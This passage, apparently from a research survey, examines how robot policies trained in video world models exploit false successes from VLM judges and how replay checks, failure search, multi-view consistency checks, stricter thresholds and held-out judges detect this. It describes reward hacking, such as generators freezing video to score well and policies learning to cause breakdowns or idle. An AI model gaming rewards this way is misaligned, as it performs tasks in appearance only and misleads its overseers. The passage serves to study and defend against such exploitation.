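The gain on Spatial is large and appears at every checkpoint, but there is no clear effect on Object or Goal. If each rate comes from 500 trials, as in Wang and colleagues' LIBERO tests, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about three points from chance alone. The Spatial gain at 200 steps is nearly three times that, while the changes on Object and Goal are smaller than one standard error. Differences between training runs would add to the noise. Without the score, the Object rate rose by 3.8 points and then fell by 4.6 across checkpoints, which is more than the score's apparent effect there.

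The figures at 200 steps without the score are also identical to those the researchers report for WoVR, the strongest competing method in their main comparison. The lead over WoVR and the benefit of the score are therefore the same result.

The researchers give two accounts of how they chose α. In one, they selected it separately for each suite and reported those results in the main comparison. In the other, they fixed it at 0.3 for all suites, for fairness. The main comparison fits the second account, since it lists 61.6% for Goal, the result for α = 0.3. With α = 1, Goal reached 66.2%, above the 64.0% reached without the score.

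They attribute the need for a stronger penalty on Goal to more severe hallucination there. That is plausible, but the evidence is a success rate on the same suite they used to choose the penalty strength α. Picking the best of several values after seeing the test results tends to favour the method even if the penalty does nothing. A fair test would be to choose α on some tasks and report results on others.

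The physical trials show the same trend as the LIBERO results but are weak evidence. On a G1 robot, the researchers ran 20 trials per method on each of two tasks, putting a tissue in a box and hanging headphones on a stand. The starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and *HaWMPO* in 32. If two policies were equally good, a difference of five or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time, and a difference of three or more about half the time. Reliably detecting a true improvement from WoVR's 72.5% to *HaWMPO*'s 80% would take roughly 500 trials per method. The researchers call these results preliminary.

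Most importantly, they don't report how imagined success compared with real success, with or without the score, so the gain on Spatial doesn't show that the exploitation gap shrank. They also argue that updating the world model during training, as the original WoVR does, would add to the gain from the score. That may not hold, because a world model that keeps learning from the latest policy would make fewer of the errors that the score is meant to suppress.

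### Generating the same attempt twice

Wang and colleagues use a simpler signal and apply it to the whole attempt. During training, they take every rollout that the judge passes and replay it with fresh noise, as they did with the bbq sauce. If the second verdict is Failure, they drop the attempt from its group, because a video generator tends to produce different outcomes when it is uncertain. This avoids both weaknesses of the multiplied reward, since a lone false success is removed entirely and an early hallucination counts against the final verdict.

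They measured the effect of this check with two world models. One had not trained on any of the four LIBERO suites, and the other had also trained on ten demonstrations from each. Each entry gives the policy's success rate without the check, then with it.

| Suite | World model new to the suite | World model with ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 64.0 → 65.8 | 72.4 → 73.2 |
| Object | 46.0 → 47.2 | 56.4 → 60.2 |
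| Goal | 56.8 → 60.2 | 58.2 → 58.4 |
| Long | 30.8 → 35.8 | 30.8 → 36.6 |
| Average | 49.4 → 52.3 | 54.5 → 57.1 |

Most of the individual gains are within the noise of 500 trials, but all eight are positive, so chance is a poor explanation. The gains are largest on Long, where errors have the most time to build up. Wang and colleagues note that the check helps little when the underlying signal is bad, as with the first world model on Object and the judge on Goal.

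Whether the check removes a false success depends on where the randomness lies. In the earlier invented example, the policy sometimes brushes the block's edge, and the world model shows a brush as a success 60% of the time, while a proper grip succeeds 40% of the time. Suppose the result of a grip depends on the arm's exact movements, so replaying the same actions gives the same result, but the result of a brush depends on the noise. Grips still earn reward 40% of the time. Only 36% of brushes pass twice, so counting contradicted attempts as failures would make brushing the worse choice. Dropping them instead leaves 76 of every 100 brushes in the group, and 36 of those earn reward. That is 47%, so brushing still looks better than gripping.

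If the world model showed the brush succeeding every time, the replay would remove nothing. As with the bbq sauce, the second verdict may differ only because the judge's answers vary. Asking the judge twice about the same video would show how much of the gain comes from this variation.

### Searching for a plausible failure

If a grasp slips in one generated video out of ten, a single replay will usually miss it. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such failures deliberately. Many video world models are diffusion models, which turn a block of random noise into a video. Once the actions and starting frames are fixed, the noise determines the video. In the study's robot world model, the noise consists of 57,600 numbers. Seo and colleagues adjust these numbers over ten steps to move the video towards a failure described in words, such as "the coffee beans spill".

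A VLM is asked whether the video matches its description, and one part of the score is how strongly it favors "yes" over "no". The method makes small changes to the noise to increase this part. Doing only this would soon produce noise unlike anything in the video model's training, and the videos would become implausible. A second part of the score therefore keeps the noise statistically ordinary by checking its overall size, the independence of its parts and its spread of spatial frequencies.

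The researchers first tested the search on a toy problem with known answers. A simulated car's steering reversed at random on 20% of steps, and the task was to determine whether a given sequence of actions could lead the car into a forbidden zone. Across 5,000 cases, the search found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Ordinary sampling missed many more failures, even with ten videos per case. Without the component that keeps the noise typical, the search reported failures that could not happen.

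With the robot world model, they replayed the actions from 100 real failed attempts, and people judged whether the generated videos showed failure. Random sampling with the same computing budget revealed 54% of the failures, and the search revealed 94%. It is sobering that, with random sampling, the world model made nearly half of these real failures look like successes even after several tries. But the test set contained only failures, so the 94% doesn't show how many good attempts the search would wrongly judge to be failures. Some examples are reassuring, such as the search producing a spill from an open bag of coffee but not from a closed one.

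Seo and colleagues then used the search to improve a VLA policy. They fine-tuned it on 40 successful demonstrations per task, giving full weight to those that still succeeded under the search and a weight of 0.1 to the rest. The success rate rose from 39% to 71%, with 20 rollouts per task. The gain shows that the world model's plausible failures help identify which successes were lucky. It isn't evidence about exploitation, because the policy learned from recorded real successes and never acted inside the world model.

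Reinforcement learning could use the search as a defence by rewarding an attempt only if it survives the worst outcome the search can find. This would catch false successes that depend on lucky noise far more reliably than one replay. It would also make the policy avoid actions that are good on average but sometimes fail, even where the world model predicts the odds correctly. The VLM that guides the search can also be exploited. Seo and colleagues warn that its score can rise without any meaningful change in the video, which would leave real risks undiscovered. The immediate obstacle is speed, since current video models take several minutes per imagined future and reinforcement learning needs thousands.

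The search also can't find failures that the world model can't generate. Seo and colleagues steered a driving model towards collisions before and after training it on videos of collisions. Before that training, the search could not produce a convincing crash. This result supports their claim that the method stays within what is plausible under the model. But a world model trained mostly on good grasps may be unable to generate a slip, and the search would then return a robot policy's false success as the worst case.

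## Consistency checks across frames and camera views

Searching for failures works only when the world model can generate them. A consistency check avoids this limit by comparing the generated frames with one another. If several frames show the same solid scene, the positions of objects must match across them. The check is attractive for imagined training because it needs no record of the real outcome, but a consistent video can still be wrong about what would really happen.

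### Lifting pixels into 3D and projecting them back

The usual check is *reprojection*. Suppose the world model generates what two cameras, A and B, would record at the same moment.

1. A pretrained network estimates the depth of every pixel (its distance along the viewing direction) and each camera's pose (its position and orientation). Many recent papers use VGGT, which predicts both from ordinary images.
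2. Each pixel (u, v) in A, with depth Z, becomes a point in space. For a camera with focal length f in pixels and image centre (c_x, c_y),

   X = (u − c_x)Z / f and Y = (v − c_y)Z / f

3. The estimated poses give a rotation R and a translation t that move the point into B's coordinates. Projecting it gives the pixel where B should show it:

   (X′, Y′, Z′) = R(X, Y, Z) + t

   u′ = fX′/Z′ + c_x and v′ = fY′/Z′ + c_y

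4. Where the two images overlap, the check compares the colour and depth that A's points predict with those in B.

The same steps work for two frames from one moving camera, provided nothing in the scene moves in between.

Suppose two cameras look straight down at a table, each with f = 500 and an image of 640 × 480 pixels centred on (320, 240). Camera B is 20 cm to the right of camera A. The top of a red block is 1.00 m below the cameras, and the grey table is 1.05 m below them. The middle of the block appears at pixel (370, 240) in A, so it is X = 50 × 1.00 / 500 = 0.10 m to the right of A. It is therefore 0.10 m to the left of B and should appear there at u′ = 320 − 50 = 270. If the world model draws the block 2 cm too far left in B, it appears at u′ = 260.

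A ten-pixel error is large enough to detect if the depth estimates are accurate. But if the network overestimated the block's depth in A by 10%, the predicted position would move by nine pixels, almost as much as the error.

### Scoring robot video from several cameras

Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorM*, built a check of this kind for robot video and called it RIGIS. They warn that standard 3D estimators can smooth over the inconsistencies in generated video. RIGIS therefore estimates each view's depth separately and uses a joint estimate only to put the views on a common scale. It pools the 3D points from all the views, draws them back into each camera, and gives each view two scores:

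colour score = 1 − root-mean-square colour difference

depth score = 1 − (mean depth difference / median depth)²

The view's score is the average of the two. RIGIS multiplies the scores of all views at each moment, so one bad view lowers the result. It then averages the results over time. That average makes up half of the final score. The other half measures how steady the estimated camera poses and lens settings stay, since the real cameras are fixed.

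To test RIGIS, two annotators rated how consistent the views were in 300 generated multi-view videos, using a three-point scale. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.749 for RIGIS and 0.326 for VLM judges. So the geometric measure captures much of what people notice and VLMs miss. However, the annotators did not rate whether the robot's actions would have worked.

Under these formulas, a small error barely lowers the score because the score averages over the whole image. If the block in the example is 5 cm square, or 25 pixels across, drawing A's points into B gives about 500 mismatched pixels out of roughly 260,000 shared ones. If red and grey differ by 0.8 on a 0 to 1 scale for each colour channel, the colour score is 0.965 and the depth score is almost exactly 1. B therefore scores 0.98, even though a 2 cm error can decide whether a grasp holds.

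Le Thien and colleagues also built KIVA, a single-view check that uses the robot's known dimensions. A model trained on real recordings estimates the 3D positions of points on the robot from the video. KIVA tests whether the distance between two connected points matches the real length of that part and, for single-arm robots, whether any point moves too abruptly. On 291 videos, KIVA's agreement with human labels was 73.5%, against 58.4% for the strongest VLM. Because KIVA checks only the robot's body, it can detect a forearm that stretches but not a block that should have slipped from an intact gripper.

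### What to do with moving objects

Comparing frames over time is harder because anything that moves between them violates the assumption that the scene is rigid. Three 2026 papers handle this in different ways, but all use the check to reward general video generators for consistent output during training.

In *VGGRPO*, An, Kupyn and colleagues (2026) estimate *scene flow*, the 3D motion of each point, and discard the points that move. They project the rest into every frame and compare depths. The reward is the negative of the average error over the three worst frames, so a brief failure still lowers the reward.

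*GeoFlow* (Ackermann, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the observed *optical flow*, the movement of each pixel between two frames, with the flow that the camera's motion alone would cause in a static scene. A separate term measures whether objects keep their appearance as they move.

*WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to track the objects that are supposed to move, masks them out, and compares colours over everything else. It argues against identifying moving regions by their motion, because a wall that warps by mistake appears to be moving, so a flow-based method discounts the region it should penalise. With object masks, the warped wall stays in the colour comparison. A VLM judges the masked objects separately, using a checklist written for each video.

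All three papers report large reductions in *epipolar error*, which none of these rewards uses directly. In a rigid scene, a point seen in one frame must appear on a particular line in another, and the error is its distance from that line.

| Training reward | Generator and test videos | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGRPO | Wan2.2-5B, static scenes | 0.142 | 0.093 |
| VGGRPO | Wan2.1-1B, static scenes | 0.133 | 0.102 |
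| GeoFlow | Wan2.1-1.3B, static scenes, simple prompts | 2.153 | 1.096 |
| GeoFlow | Wan2.1-1.3B, dynamic scenes, simple prompts | 7.351 | 3.980 |
| WorldAlign | Wan2.2-5B, static regions | 0.463 | 0.321 |
| WorldAlign | Wan2.1-14B, static regions | 0.469 | 0.264 |

The scales differ between papers, so only changes within a row are meaningful. In 60 side-by-side judgments of the 14-billion-parameter model, human raters also found the static scene more consistent after WorldAlign training in 73.3% of cases and less consistent in 15.0%.

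Ackermann and colleagues' training halved the epipolar error on static scenes with simple prompts, but the overall consistency score from Gemini, a VLM, rose only from 8.461 to 8.466. A VLM judge and a geometric check therefore seem to respond to different errors, which is a good reason to try using them together.

### Scoring well by standing still

A video in which nothing changes is perfectly consistent. He and colleagues call this the "trivial solution", and their ablation shows how strongly optimisation favours it. They trained one generator with different versions of the reward and tested each on 100 videos. The motion column gives overall movement as measured by a standard benchmark, and the last column gives the share of videos in which the VLM found that the subject moved as intended.

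| Reward | Reprojection error | Motion | Subject moves as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.0396 | 0.63 | 63% |
| Reprojection without masks | 0.0223 | 0.24 | 18% |
| Reprojection with masks | 0.0215 | 0.42 | 55% |
| With masks and camera term | 0.0262 | 0.70 | 64% |
| With masks, camera term and checklist | 0.0260 | 0.72 | 85% |

Without masks, the generator learned to freeze both the camera and the subject. Masking the subject fixed part of this, but the generator could still hold the camera nearly still. WorldAlign therefore adds a camera-motion term,

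camera reward = −max(0, τ − m)

where m is the average movement plus the average rotation of the camera between neighbouring frames, and τ is a small threshold. Adding the term restored the motion and raised the reprojection error from 0.0215 to 0.0262. About a quarter of the apparent gain in consistency had therefore depended on keeping the camera still. The remaining gain seems real, although He and colleagues trained each version only once.

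The camera-motion term requires movement but does not check whether the movement is correct. Sun, Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Distilling Dense Trajectory Teachers for Large-Motion Video World Models*, tested a generator that should follow a specified camera path. When they made the steps between frames eight times larger, the deviation from the path rose from 0.518 to 0.713, while the 3D-consistency error fell slightly, from 0.700 to 0.691. Because the consistency error did not reveal the larger deviation, they also reward agreement between the estimated camera path and the specified one.

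Robot video usually combines a fixed camera with one on the wrist. With a fixed camera, a camera-motion term makes no sense, and some of the scores favour a frozen arm outright. GeoFlow's flow error for a pixel is

|observed flow − camera flow| / (|observed flow| + |camera flow| + 1)

If the camera doesn't move, the camera flow is zero, so a pixel on an arm that moves nine pixels between frames has an error of 9/10, the same as a background pixel that warping moved just as far. A motionless pixel has an error of zero, so the reward can favor videos with less motion. Training on it doesn't always have that effect, since motion did not fall when He and colleagues trained on GeoFlow's reward (it went from 0.63 to 0.67). RIGIS could similarly score a video that only repeats its first real frame above a recording of the robot doing the task, because the frozen video would keep that frame's agreement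 between views and get a perfect score for steady cameras.

A policy trained in a world model controls only the arm, so it can't freeze the video directly. But if consistency alone earned reward, the policy could learn to keep the arm still, or to move it slowly and out of the cameras' way. Using the check only to cancel rewards the judge has already given avoids this, since an idle arm earns nothing from the judge. Researchers would also need an equivalent of Sun and colleagues' path term, which tests whether the generated arm goes where the actions send it. KIVA already estimates the arm's 3D position from video, so comparing that position with the commanded one would be a natural extension.

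### A consistent grasp that would have slipped

In the earlier example, the gripper holds the block by its corner, a grasp that would slip in reality. If both camera views show the block in the gripper at the same height, the reprojection error is still close to zero. Like several judges of one video, the views agree because they share the generator's mistake. Training a generator for consistency might even make such mistakes harder to detect, by removing the visual flaws that sometimes accompany them but not improving the physics.

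Checks over time have a further problem with grasps, because the arm and the block both move. If the check masks them, as WorldAlign would, it ignores the grasp. If it leaves them in, it counts a genuine lift as an inconsistency, because the block is no longer where it was in the earlier frame. Wang and colleagues' "ghosting", in which a block that the arm has moved reappears at its starting point, shows the same difficulty. The pixels there change from block to table when the arm lifts the block, and from table to block when it reappears. A reprojection check penalises both changes, although only the reappearance is an error.

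Comparing camera views from the same instant avoids the problem of objects moving between images. RIGIS can therefore detect a block that is in the gripper in one view and on the table in another. This version of the check is the most useful for manipulation, but it tests positions, not forces. Le Thien and colleagues state that neither of their scores verifies contact, and that both cover only rigid motion, which excludes tasks such as folding a towel.

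### Asking the judge again from another camera

A second camera view can also help without a reprojection score. The system generates the same moment from another angle, and the judge evaluates it again. This mainly addresses judge error. For example, when the arm hovers above the table and the gripper, block and box overlap in the picture, a side view would show the gap.

One way to get that view is to re-render the scene by lifting the existing pixels into 3D and drawing them from a new angle. This adds no new guess about what happened, so it can't expose a generator error. It also leaves holes wherever the original camera had no view and inherits any mistake in the estimated depth. If the depth network places the hovering block inside the box, the side view will too.

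The alternative is for the world model to generate the second view. Savov, Ailuro and colleagues (2026) do this for street scenes in *Momentum*, using groups of eight cameras. They note that generating each group separately can make objects duplicate or disappear between viewpoints, so they project a neighbouring group's video into the new viewpoint and generate from that. This makes the world more coherent but the second view less useful as evidence, because a view generated from another will tend to show the same outcome, even if it is wrong. Views generated separately can contradict each other and so reveal that an outcome is uncertain, although some contradictions will be harmless.

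At best, a second generated view helps about as much as a second independent judge, and a false success that appears in both views still passes the check. The second view may also be worse than the first, as the generated wrist video was in *RoboWorld*. No published study appears to have measured how many false successes a second generated view removes.

### The missing test on policy rewards

Researchers have mostly used these scores to train or grade video generators. Le Thien and colleagues, for instance, used theirs to find which ways of speeding up a world model damage its output least. No published study appears to use a reprojection score to cancel or reduce the task reward of a policy trained in a world model. The learned score in *HaWMPO* comes closest, but its training labels come from comparing generated frames with real ones, not with each other.

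GeoFlow's reward processes eight frames per second on one GPU, so a 256-frame rollout would take about half a minute. That is slow for a training loop but much faster than searching for plausible failures. Setting the threshold is a bigger obstacle than computing time. On short tasks, average RIGIS scores relative to real video ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 across robot types, while two world models on the same robot type differed by at most 0.02. A threshold chosen for one robot and camera layout would probably be wrong for another.

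Before training a policy, researchers could find out whether any threshold would work. They would collect imagined rollouts that the judge passed, replay the actions in LIBERO, and compare the consistency scores of genuine and false successes. If the two sets of scores overlap almost completely, a veto can't help. They should also try scoring only the area around the gripper. In the example with the misplaced block, restricting the comparison to a 50 × 50 pixel window around the block lowers B's score from 0.98 to 0.82.

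If the scores differ, the training experiment needs three copies of the same policy in the same world model. One would train on the judge's verdict alone, and one on the verdict with the veto. The third would lose rewards at random, at the same rate as the veto cancels them, because cancelling any successes changes the comparison within each group. Replaying rewarded rollouts at each checkpoint would show what share were false successes for each copy.

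A weak veto would help little. Suppose 20% of rewarded rollouts are false successes, and the veto removes 30% of those along with 10% of the genuine ones. The false-success share falls only to 16%. The remaining false successes are those rendered most consistently, and they still earn full reward, so further training could push the policy towards them.

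## Judges compared with human labels: thresholds, prompts and held-out judges

A consistency veto can cancel only rewards the judge has already given, and it is safe against an idle arm only if the judge never passes one. The judge's accuracy therefore still matters. Researchers can measure it by having people label a set of rollouts and comparing the judge's verdicts with those labels. On generated rollouts, this comparison measures judge error but misses most generator error.

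Precision and recall summarise such a test. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people label as successes, and recall is the share of labelled successes that the judge passes. One minus precision is the false-success share, before counting any generator errors.

### A stricter threshold

*VLAW* filters imagined rollouts with a small version of Qwen3-VL that watches 16 frames of each one. The researchers found the released model too inaccurate, so they fine-tuned it on labelled rollouts from the first round of robot trials. They also found that its yes-or-no answers let through too many failures, so they pass a rollout only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8.

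They compared the two rules on 40 trajectories that they had labelled by hand, 22 successes and 18 failures:

| Rule | Successes passed | Successes missed | Failures passed | Failures caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 65% | 68% |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 | 83% | 45% |

The threshold cut the false-success share from 35% to 17%, but it mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another, so the number of correct verdicts rose only from 25 to 26.

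Forty trajectories are too few to estimate these figures precisely. The 95% interval for the precision of 83% runs from about 55% to 95%. The stricter rule should only turn passes into failures, and it did so for 11 of the 23 passes. If it had picked those 11 at random, it would have caught at least six of the eight false passes about 7% of the time. The threshold is probably better than chance at removing false passes, but this is weak evidence. The appendix also omits whether the 40 trajectories were real or generated, and whether the researchers chose 0.8 using the same 40.

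The trade-off suits VLAW because a missed success only wastes some generated video. If the rates in the table hold for a batch of 500 imagined rollouts, of which 275 show a success, the plain answer would keep about 188 genuine successes and 100 false ones, while the threshold would keep 125 and 25. With 750 rollouts, the threshold would keep 188 genuine successes and only 38 false ones. The same threshold would do more harm under GRPO, which treats a missed success as a failure within its group and makes its actions less likely.

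*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) supports the preference for precision. Its experiments used simulated reward models that could read a game's internal state, so the researchers could introduce one kind of error at a time. They concluded that false positives hurt learning more than false negatives, partly by comparing their results with an agent that received no rewards from these models but still had an exploration bonus. A policy in a world model usually has only the judge's rewards, so it would learn nothing from a judge that misses every success.

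A threshold also helps less when the policy is weak. VLAW's starting policy succeeded in 22% of real attempts at drawing a circle. If 22% of the imagined attempts showed a success and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the false-success share would be 70% with the plain answer and still 46% with the threshold.

Wang and colleagues' rule, which requires at least four Success answers out of five, is a looser version of the same idea. If the model gives "Success" a probability of 0.6, five sampled answers will include at least four Successes 34% of the time, whereas a cut-off at 0.8 would never pass that rollout. The sampling rule therefore lets the policy collect some reward from borderline rollouts.

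Neither rule removes the judge's high-confidence errors, so these enter the training data. VLAW fine-tuned the judge only on data from the first of two rounds. In the second round, the judge scored a policy that had already learned from the first round's false passes. A single labelled sample can't show whether the judge's precision fell between rounds.

### Which way judges err

*RoboWorld* uses GPT-4o to score imagined rollouts from 0 to 5, for comparing policies rather than training them. When the researchers scored about 100 of the rollouts by hand, GPT-4o's average was about one point higher than theirs. They don't report a confusion matrix, so that gap could come from very different errors. GPT-4o may have added about a point to every rollout, which would do little harm to a ranking of policies. Or it may have matched the human scores on 80 rollouts and given a 5 to 20 that deserved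 a 0. In training, the second pattern would mean that a fifth of all rollouts got full reward when they deserved none.

The published examples include errors of the second kind. GPT-4o scored three rollouts 5, 5 and 4 when the scene had hardly changed. A judge like this could reward an idle arm, and a consistency veto would not cancel the reward.

More often, judges seem to give full credit for partial progress. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) compared a small VLM's verdicts with exact simulator labels on about 2,000 clips, many of which show an agent that must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal. The VLM missed 3 successes and wrongly passed 185 clips, for a precision of 69% and a recall of 99%. Of those 185 clips, 137 showed a milestone such as picking up the key, 29 showed other progress, and 19 showed neither. Gumbsch and colleagues' judge had the same tendency.

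The replay study also tested deliberately corrupted labels. The agent still succeeded in at least 96% of trials at a corruption level of 25%, but its success rate fell to between 40% and 44% at levels of 50% and 75%. The tolerance at 25% probably does not carry over to imagined training, where the labels are the agent's reward. In the replay study, the VLM's scores only helped choose which stored experience the agent practised on, so a wrong label wasted some practice.

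Long rollouts make the problem worse if the judge sees only part of them. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges of AI agents that operate computers, using screenshots instead of generated video. On one external benchmark, pooled over eight judges, 88% of the errors were false positives. Past 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% and the false-positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. *OSReward* attributes this to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which cannot confirm that a long task is complete. Judges of robot rollouts often see only a sample of frames too. GPT-4o receives one frame per second in RoboWorld, so a block that slips and settles between two frames may never appear to move.

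The 88% depends partly on how often the agents failed, since a judge can make false positives only on failed attempts. The 37% rate doesn't depend on this, because it counts only those attempts.

### Instructions to the judge

Researchers can also change what they ask the judge to look for. *World-Gymnast*'s prompt to GPT-4o warns about artefacts but doesn't specify whether the judge should excuse a flaw or fail the rollout because of it. The two choices have opposite effects on false successes. The main experiments compare finished policies, so they can't isolate the warning's effect.

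RoboWorld measured the effect of its instructions to GPT-4o. It replaced a success-or-failure verdict with a six-level scale, and told GPT-4o to judge success from the two fixed cameras and to use the wrist camera only to spot errors in the generated video. It then compared the resulting ranking of eight policies with a leaderboard of real-robot results. The rank correlation was 0.970 with both instructions, 0.922 with the success-or-failure verdict, and 0.862 when GPT-4o could also use the wrist camera to judge success. With eight policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by about 0.024, so the scale's advantage amounts to about two swaps.

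RoboWorld's scale would make a bad training reward. It is meant to give a policy credit for what it achieved before the world model broke down:

| Score | What the rollout shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | The task is complete |
| 4 | The robot nearly succeeds, or the video breaks down after it has begun handling the object |
| 3 | The video breaks down as the robot touches the object |
| 2 | The robot moves near the object without touching it |
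| 1 | The video breaks down as the robot approaches |
| 0 | Anything else |

This is reasonable when comparing policies, because the breakdown isn't the policy's fault. But a policy trained on these scores would get a higher score for touching the object in a way that breaks the video (3 or 4) than for stopping beside it (2), so it would learn to cause breakdowns.

The prompt also requires the judge to see the robot clearly interacting with the object and to check neighbouring frames before declaring success. GPT-4o still passed unchanged scenes, so putting a sensible rule in the prompt does not guarantee that the judge applies it.

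The most detailed instructions come from Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*. Their world model takes a rendering of the moving robot as input, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the video it generates. The prompt warns that the video may show a success the robot didn't cause, and lists three errors that must not count as success:

- **Weak contact:** the object moves while the gripper is only near it or barely touches it.
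- **Coasting:** the object keeps moving towards its goal after the gripper has let go or stopped.
- **Frame jumps:** the goal state appears right after a sudden break in the video.

Gemini receives all 81 frames and must answer in a fixed order. It first selects what caused the object to move, from options such as "robot pushed", "teleported" or "moved on its own", then judges whether the task succeeded. This order is meant to keep the judge from choosing an explanation to fit a convincing final frame.

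These rules let a judge detect some generator errors that leave visible traces. They would miss the error with the block that should have slipped from the gripper, because the gripper is in firm contact, the block moves only while held, and no frame jumps. The rule about coasting can also make a judge reject genuine successes. Alzayer and colleagues tell Gemini that objects have no momentum in their simulated environment, but a real drawer can slide shut after a push.

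They used the judge to choose among up to ten imagined action sequences, and the robot succeeded more often as the number of candidates grew. So the world model and the judge together choose better than chance. But the experiments didn't include a plainer prompt, so we can't tell how much the three rules or the order of the answers helped. OSReward found, again on computer tasks, that letting a judge reason before its verdict improved accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest model and 0.4 points for the strongest. If the same holds for video, the order of the answers would matter little for a model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

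In another experiment by Alzayer and colleagues, people scored the generated rollouts and counted progress without contact as failure. (The main text describes manual scoring, although an appendix assigns policy evaluation to Gemini.) The success rates in the generated rollouts correlated closely with the simulator's (0.982) but were consistently higher, even though people were applying the right rule. This suggests that some generator errors leave no visible trace, which may limit how much any prompt can improve a judge.

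The WorldArena benchmark supplies a real reference trajectory, which should help with judge error by showing the judge what success looks like in that scene. The reference could reveal a generator error only if it recorded the same actions the policy took. No such recording exists during training, because those actions are new.

### Optimising the prompt

After the nut-fitting policy had earned rising rewards without ever completing its task, Gumbsch and colleagues optimised the judge's prompt.

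Tuning the judge's prompt on labelled examples is a natural remedy for premature verdicts. A generic prompt may have the judge check only whether the robot has put the can in its place, whereas a better one can require that the can is resting in the right spot and that the gripper has released it. But tuning can only correct errors that show up on the labelled examples. Clips cut from successful demonstrations never show the can tipping over or landing beside its target, so a judge whose prompt was tuned only on those clips could still misjudge such failures.

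Rendered frames also contain no ghost contact or frame jumps. Anyone who moves an optimised prompt from a simulator to a world model should label generated rollouts and test the prompt again on them. The judge that Qiu and colleagues tested was less accurate on generated video than on real video, so the difference between rendered and generated frames could matter.

Optimising the prompt once also shares a weakness with fine-tuning the judge once, as in VLAW. A policy trained with the new prompt will fail in different ways from those in the labelled examples, which predate that training. It would be safer to label a sample of newly rewarded rollouts at intervals, revise the prompt, and test it on clips not used in the revision.

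### What a held-out judge can detect

Labelling rollouts by hand throughout training takes a lot of work, and a held-out judge can do part of it automatically.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 rollouts were rewarded: 70 genuine successes, 20 failures that the training judge misread, and 10 generator errors that look like successes. A held-out judge that misreads 6% of visible failures and rejects 10% of rollouts that look successful would reject 19 of the 20 misread failures, 1 of the 10 generator errors and 7 genuine successes. These 27 rejections are close in number to the 30 false successes, but only by luck, since they include 7 genuine successes and leave out 9 of the generator errors.

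If the held-out judge shared half of the training judge's misreadings, it would reject only about 17 rollouts, and the policy would look less exploitative even though it had not changed. The trend over training is therefore more informative than any single rejection count, provided the held-out judge's errors stay about the same. Labelling a few of its rejections would show how many of those were genuine successes.

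Models from the same family are likely to share misreadings, as reward models from a single pretraining run did in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. VLAW uses a version of Qwen3-VL, as do Wang and colleagues. Using one to check the other would be convenient, but a fine-tuned copy probably makes many of the same mistakes as the original.

Judges from different model families can still share errors when they watch the same videos. RoboWorld replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared the results with real-robot scores across the eight policies. The correlation fell only from 0.989 to 0.944, and the order of the policies stayed largely the same, so the ranking doesn't appear to depend on one judge. But both judges watched the same generated videos, and neither had supplied a training reward, so their agreement is weak evidence of what would happen after a policy had trained against one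 of them. Giving the held-out judge more frames or another camera would help it catch errors caused by sparse sampling.

A held-out judge is a stronger check when it scores the final product. *From Handcrafted to Generative* (2026) trains an icon generator using a verifier that looks for drawing defects, then evaluates the generator with an independent VLM judge. The independent check was worthwhile because only about 70% of the defects the verifier reported were real, on 769 labelled cases from 136 icons. An icon is good if it looks right to a good judge, but a generated video that looks right may still show something the robot can't do.

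For the same reason, another test in the training world model is a weak check, even with a new judge. World-Gymnast estimates a finished policy's performance in the world model used to train it before running the policy on a robot. This can screen out a policy that has become obviously worse, but not one that has learned to exploit the world model's errors, because those errors will earn it a good score again.

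### Using up a held-out judge

A held-out judge is no longer held out once its scores influence the policy, even if they are used only to choose which checkpoint to keep. Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints that all have a true success rate of 50%, and a perfectly accurate held-out judge scores 200 rollouts from each. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points from sampling alone, so the highest of the 20 scores will be about 57%. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh rollouts removes this bias.

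Fresh rollouts don't correct a judge's systematic errors. Suppose checkpoint A succeeds 50% of the time and the held-out judge passes 5% of its failures, for a score of 52.5%. Checkpoint B succeeds only 45% of the time, but the judge passes 20% of its failures because they have shifted towards a kind it often misses, so B scores 56%. New rollouts from both checkpoints would give similar scores, so the researcher would keep B, the worse policy.

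The same thing happens when a researcher uses the held-out judge to decide when to stop training, to set a penalty's strength or to revise the training judge's prompt. Each decision passes a little information from the judge to the policy. A few decisions probably do little damage, since they pass on far less information than thousands of rewards, but a hundred comparisons between checkpoints amount to a search for rollouts that the held-out judge overrates.

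To avoid this, researchers can use one judge for training, another for choosing checkpoints and settings, and a third that scores only the final policy. The third should come from a different model family and not be used for any earlier decision. If it rates the chosen policy much lower than the second judge did, the selection probably favoured policies that the second judge overrated. Even if all three agree, generator error remains, and measuring it requires running the policy's actions outside the world model.

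## Checking imagined successes against robots, simulators and people

Researchers usually re-check only a small sample of imagined successes, so the value of re-checking depends on how they draw the sample and how often the checker is wrong.

### What a sample of checks can show

To estimate the share of false successes, a researcher draws rollouts at random from those that earned reward, repeats their actions on a robot or in a simulator, and counts the failures. Checking the most doubtful-looking rollouts instead is a good way to find hacks, but it will probably overstate the share.

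If a fraction p of rewarded rollouts are false successes, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − p)^n. For n = 60 and p = 4.9%, that chance is 5%, so if 60 checks find no false successes, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 5%. This upper bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 checks that find no false successes.

When some checks fail, the range of plausible failure rates is wide. Twelve failures in 100 checks imply a rate between about 7% and 20%, and 36 in 300 imply one between 9% and 16%. A researcher needs about 200 checks at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled from 10% to 20%. These figures assume that the researcher fixes the number of checks in advance. Wan and colleagues point to statistical tests that remain valid when the researcher decides along the way when to stop.

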